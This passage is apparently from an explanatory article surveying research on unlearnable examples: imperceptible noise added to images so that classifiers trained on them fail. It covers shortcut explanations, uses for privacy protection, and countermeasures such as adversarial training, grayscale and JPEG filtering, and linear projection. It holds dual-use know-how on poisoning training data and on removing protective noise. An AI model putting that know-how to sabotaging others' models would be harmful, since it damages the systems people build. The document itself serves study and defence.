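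The simplest objective in the table did the most damage. It also took less computing than the generator, which needed five to seven days on a graphics card even for simple data sets. Researchers have still returned to the two-level form. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes one method that treats the task as a Stackelberg game and trains a generator to approximate the equilibrium, much as TGDA does for a small share of poisoned images.

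### Noise as a shortcut

Minimising the training loss and maximising a fixed network's loss are opposite aims, yet both kinds of noise ruin the victim's network. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for what the methods have in common. They took the noise without the images, gave each pattern the label of its image, and trained a linear classifier on these pairs. It fitted the generator's noise, the error-minimizing noise and the adversarial noise with assigned wrong classes perfectly. It reached 91.5% accuracy on ordinary adversarial noise and only 49.9% on the clean images. Noise that a linear classifier can sort by class is called linearly separable.

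Yu and colleagues concluded that the noise serves as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. The network can easily fit the labels using the noise, so it learns little about the pictures and does poorly at test time, when the noise is missing. Similarly, a network that has often seen cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow that isn't on grass.

Tiny changes can outweigh the picture because they add up over many pixels. Suppose every image of a class has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same pattern adds 8/255 to half of them and subtracts 8/255 from the other half. A linear classifier can detect the pattern by adding the values it raises and subtracting those it lowers. The pattern contributes 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, to the total. If the picture's own values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, they contribute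 a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14. The pattern therefore shifts the total by almost seven standard deviations, although each value changes by only about 3% of the scale. This is only a rough guide, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other.

Feng and colleagues had already found signs of this in 2019. When they gave their trained CIFAR-10 network only the noise, it predicted the correct class for 78.57% of the training noise and 72.98% of the noise generated for test images. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the noise.

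To test whether a shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without a network or optimisation. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered random points around it, one for each image. They then turned every coordinate of a point into an 8 × 8 patch of equal values, joined the patches into a picture, and scaled it down until the average change per pixel was about 6/255. This took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for the error-minimizing and adversarial noise. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.69% to 13.54%.

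The experiment shows that simple separable noise can do as much damage as most of the optimised kinds. It does not quite support the paper's stronger claim that linear separability is sufficient. The same procedure without the patches still gives separable noise, but networks trained on images with that noise classified clean images well. The random cropping and flipping that victims commonly use during training probably scrambles fine-grained noise but leaves large patches recognisable. A shortcut therefore has to be both simple and able to survive such changes.

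### What the shortcut account leaves open

The noise does not have to be linearly separable either. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports that autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours according to a fixed rule, made data unlearnable even though a linear classifier fitted the noise with only 39.58% accuracy. The paper suggests that other methods produce linearly separable noise because their optimisers find that solution easily. A network could still use autoregressive noise as a shortcut, but the shortcut would be more complicated than the one described in the 2021 account.

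Shortcuts alone also don't explain the accuracy figures. A network that had learned only a shortcut should be reduced to guessing when the shortcut is missing, and so be right about 10% of the time. Networks trained on data with adversarial noise were right only 6.25% of the time, so they must have learned something systematically wrong.

Fowl and colleagues explain this by arguing that noise that makes a trained network classify a dog as a cat contains features typical of cats, even if people cannot see them. The victim learns to associate these features with the label "dog" and later classifies real cats as dogs. In their tests, victims did confuse the same classes that the attacker had paired. When the researchers relabelled the noisy images with the classes that the fixed network predicted, victims reached 75.69% accuracy on clean images instead of 6.25%, so the noise had carried useful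 information under the wrong labels.

This explanation fits adversarial noise better than error-minimizing noise, which pushes an image towards its correct class, or synthetic noise, which has nothing to do with real objects. It is also compatible with the shortcut account, since features of the wrong class can serve as a shortcut. But separability alone does not predict the damage well. Of the kinds of noise that Yu and colleagues measured, ordinary adversarial noise was the least separable and did the most harm. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) offers another explanation, based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, so the question was still open five years on.

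### From attack to protection

Cinà and colleagues call the all-points setting very demanding for an attacker, because few attackers can alter most of the data that someone else collects from many sources. The owner of the data, however, can alter all of it. Feng and colleagues had already mentioned an organisation that releases internal data for research or review but does not want the recipients to build a working model from it. Their main interest, though, was in the properties of neural networks.

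Huang and colleagues intended the noise to protect people from companies that collect personal pictures from the internet and train commercial models on them without permission. Someone can add the noise to a selfie before uploading it and still use it as a profile picture. Fowl and colleagues envisioned social media companies altering all their users' pictures, both to protect users' privacy and to keep competitors from profiting from the data.

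The terms "attacker" and "defender" have swapped as the purpose has changed. Huang and colleagues call the person who adds the noise the defender, and *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a method for removing noise as an attack on data protection. The mathematics is the same whether the person adding the noise wants to sabotage a model or to keep their own pictures out of it.

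A single user controls only their own pictures, so Huang and colleagues also tested adding noise to all the training pictures of just 50 people in a collection of photographs of 10,575 people. The network then recognised those 50 in clean photographs only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. The figure was 8% with adversarial noise and 13.6% with the synthetic noise. This is not strictly indiscriminate poisoning, because the network works normally for everybody else.

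The protection fails against a more common design for face recognition, which compares the features of two pictures to decide whether they show the same person, rather than assigning a face to one of a fixed list of people. Such a system still worked well for the 50 people, since the network had learned to compare faces from pictures of the other 10,525. Adding noise to the whole collection did stop it, lowering the score from 0.9975 to 0.5321 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. But one person cannot arrange that, and pictures of about 2,600 unprotected people are enough to train a good system.

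### Training against the worst case

Someone who wants to learn from protected images can use adversarial training, a method developed against evasion. At every step, the trainer looks for the change to each image that raises the loss most, within a limit ε, and trains the network on the changed image:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over η of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ + η), yᵢ), with every entry of η between −ε and ε

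One permitted choice of η is −δᵢ, which cancels the noise in the protected image and restores the original. The adversarial loss uses the worst permitted η, so the network's loss on the original images cannot exceed its adversarial loss on the protected ones. If the trainer makes the adversarial loss small, the network has also learned the originals, however the owner computed the noise.

Fowl and colleagues credit the idea to Tao and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed a provable defence against "delusive" poisoning, a term from Newsome, Karp and Song's 2006 paper on correctly labelled worm traffic. Mei and Zhu had advised against this type of defence in 2015, arguing that robust learning assumes clean training data, so using it after an attack would add needless protection against further changes. That is reasonable if the attacker can change the data without limit. But if the attack and the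 defence share the same small bound, the changes the defence protects against include the one that reverses the attack.

In practice, adversarial training raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 to 83.01% when trained on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial noise, and to about 79% with error-minimizing noise. Both figures are well below the 95% it reaches with clean data, partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy even without any noise. On clean ImageNet data, it reduced a 50-layer network's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. It also takes much more computation. A protector may therefore be satisfied with forcing trainers to accept lower accuracy and more computation, though a trainer with small images and simple classes can probably tolerate both.

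*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responds with noise that minimises the loss of adversarial training. The owner's noise and the network's weights are chosen to lower this loss, while the trainer's changes are chosen to raise it. By the argument above, noise that achieves a low adversarial loss can protect the originals only if it is larger than the changes the trainer guards against. The trainer can respond by guarding against larger changes, which reduces accuracy further, and the owner can then keep up only by making the noise more visible.

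### Filtering out the noise

Cheaper countermeasures alter the images before or during training in the hope of destroying the noise. Fowl and colleagues tried several on ResNet-18, using adversarial noise with assigned wrong classes:

| Countermeasure | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| None | 7.25% |
| Adding random noise | 6.55% |
| Cutting pieces out of images | 8.11% |
| Pasting patches of one image into another | 10.09% |
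| Blurring | 11.94% |
| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Limiting each gradient and adding noise to it | 24.61% |
| Adversarial training | 83.01% |

The best of four such alterations reached 58.51% against error-minimizing noise. The weakness of these methods is not surprising, because they do not target any known property of the noise.

More specific filters exploit the structure of the noise. Converting images to grayscale removes noise made of opposite changes in different colours. The usual conversion adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, so noise that raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4 changes the result by only 0.04. Noise that raises all three colours by 8 survives in full. JPEG compression divides the fine detail in each 8 × 8 block of pixels into components and rounds them, so weak noise in the detail can disappear. It records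 the average brightness of a block more exactly, so noise in large even patches should withstand mild compression better. Strong compression rounds the averages too, but it also removes detail that the network needs. Purification reconstructs each picture with a generative model, which must already have been trained to produce clean pictures.

Another filter uses the linear separability that Yu and colleagues found. As *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* describes it, the trainer first fits a linear classifier to the protected images, which gives one direction in the space of pixel values for each class. The trainer then removes these directions from every image and trains the real network on what remains. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the same space, the filtered image is

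x − QQᵀx

For CIFAR-10, this removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions, so the images lose little. When all images of a class share the same noise, there are only ten noise patterns, so removing ten directions can be enough to eliminate them. The method works less well against autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier cannot capture. A data owner who knows about the method can therefore choose noise that resists it, whereas adversarial training does not depend on the noise pattern.

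Another weakness of shared noise is that a trainer who obtains the original of one protected picture can subtract it from the protected version to recover the noise for the whole class. Separate noise for each image avoids this.

### A share of clean data

All the dramatic losses of accuracy require that the victim has no clean data. Huang and colleagues put error-minimizing noise on only part of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared two networks, one trained on everything and one on the clean part alone:

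| Share of images with noise | Trained on the clean part only | Trained on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 92.56% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 89.77% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 84.30% | 86.85% |
| 100% | – | 19.93% |

A trainer with 20% clean data therefore gets nearly 87% accuracy without removing any noise. With adversarial noise, 10% clean data was enough for 85.34% accuracy. The method fails as sabotage once the victim has a modest amount of clean data, which supports the doubts of Cinà and colleagues about such attacks.

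A protector should judge the same figures by how much the protected images helped the trainer. With 10,000 clean images, adding 40,000 protected ones raised accuracy from 84.30% to 86.85%. Adding another 10,000 clean images instead would have raised it to 89.77%. The protected images therefore still helped the trainer, though all 40,000 helped less than 10,000 more clean ones would have.

Even this small gain defeats the purpose, according to *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025). In its example, a network trained on the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy, and adding a half protected by existing methods raised that to 92.51%. The gain depends on the accuracy reached with the clean half alone. Fowl and colleagues got 92.48% from half the data, and adding the other half with adversarial noise lowered this to 92.20%.

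*When Priors Backfire* (2026) presents a method called BAIT. When 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images carried BAIT's noise, the model was slightly less accurate than one trained on the clean images alone. At higher shares, the protected images again helped the trainer a little, though less than images protected by the other methods tested. Such noise can thus make a user's pictures nearly worthless to a trainer who has many others, but it cannot make them do noticeable harm.

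### Certificates and pretrained networks

All these figures describe particular networks and training methods, and a trainer can always try others, so some recent work looks for guarantees. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* summarises one such method, *Provably Unlearnable Examples*, which derives a certified upper limit on the test accuracy a network can reach by smoothing over variations in the network's parameters. A low limit cannot hold for every trainer, because anyone who also has clean pictures or a good network from elsewhere can exceed it. The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions about who is training and how.

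The 2025 paper on Bayes error aims for a guarantee that does not depend on the training algorithm. Its method changes the images within a bound to increase the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a given kind of data. Error-minimizing noise does nearly the opposite, since it makes the classes easier to tell apart. The paper claims that the altered images are provably harder to learn from, and reports that its noise remains effective when half the data are clean.

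Invisible changes may make the images harder to classify, but not impossible, because people can still name the objects in them. A person is a classifier too, so the true Bayes error of the protected images can be no higher than the error rate of human viewers, which is low for ordinary photographs. A method that appears to increase the Bayes error must either stay within that limit or rely on an estimate that leaves out some of what people see.

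Pretraining is a more practical threat to unlearnable examples, and it is the subject of *When Priors Backfire*. A pretrained network already has features for recognising objects, so it needs a shortcut less than a network that starts from random weights. The victims in the 2019 and 2021 experiments started from random weights, so those experiments probably overstate the protection against users who fine-tune a pretrained network. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* is also about finding noise that works under different ways of training. Other researchers have extended unlearnable examples to captioned pictures or hidden the noise in more natural-looking patterns.

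In 2026, slight noise still protects a collection well against someone who has no other data and trains an ordinary network on it from scratch. It protects the collection much less against someone who uses adversarial training, a suitable filter or a pretrained network. Huang and colleagues assume that owners cannot alter a picture after publishing it, so they must choose the noise in advance, while a company that has copied the picture can keep it until there is a better way to remove the noise.
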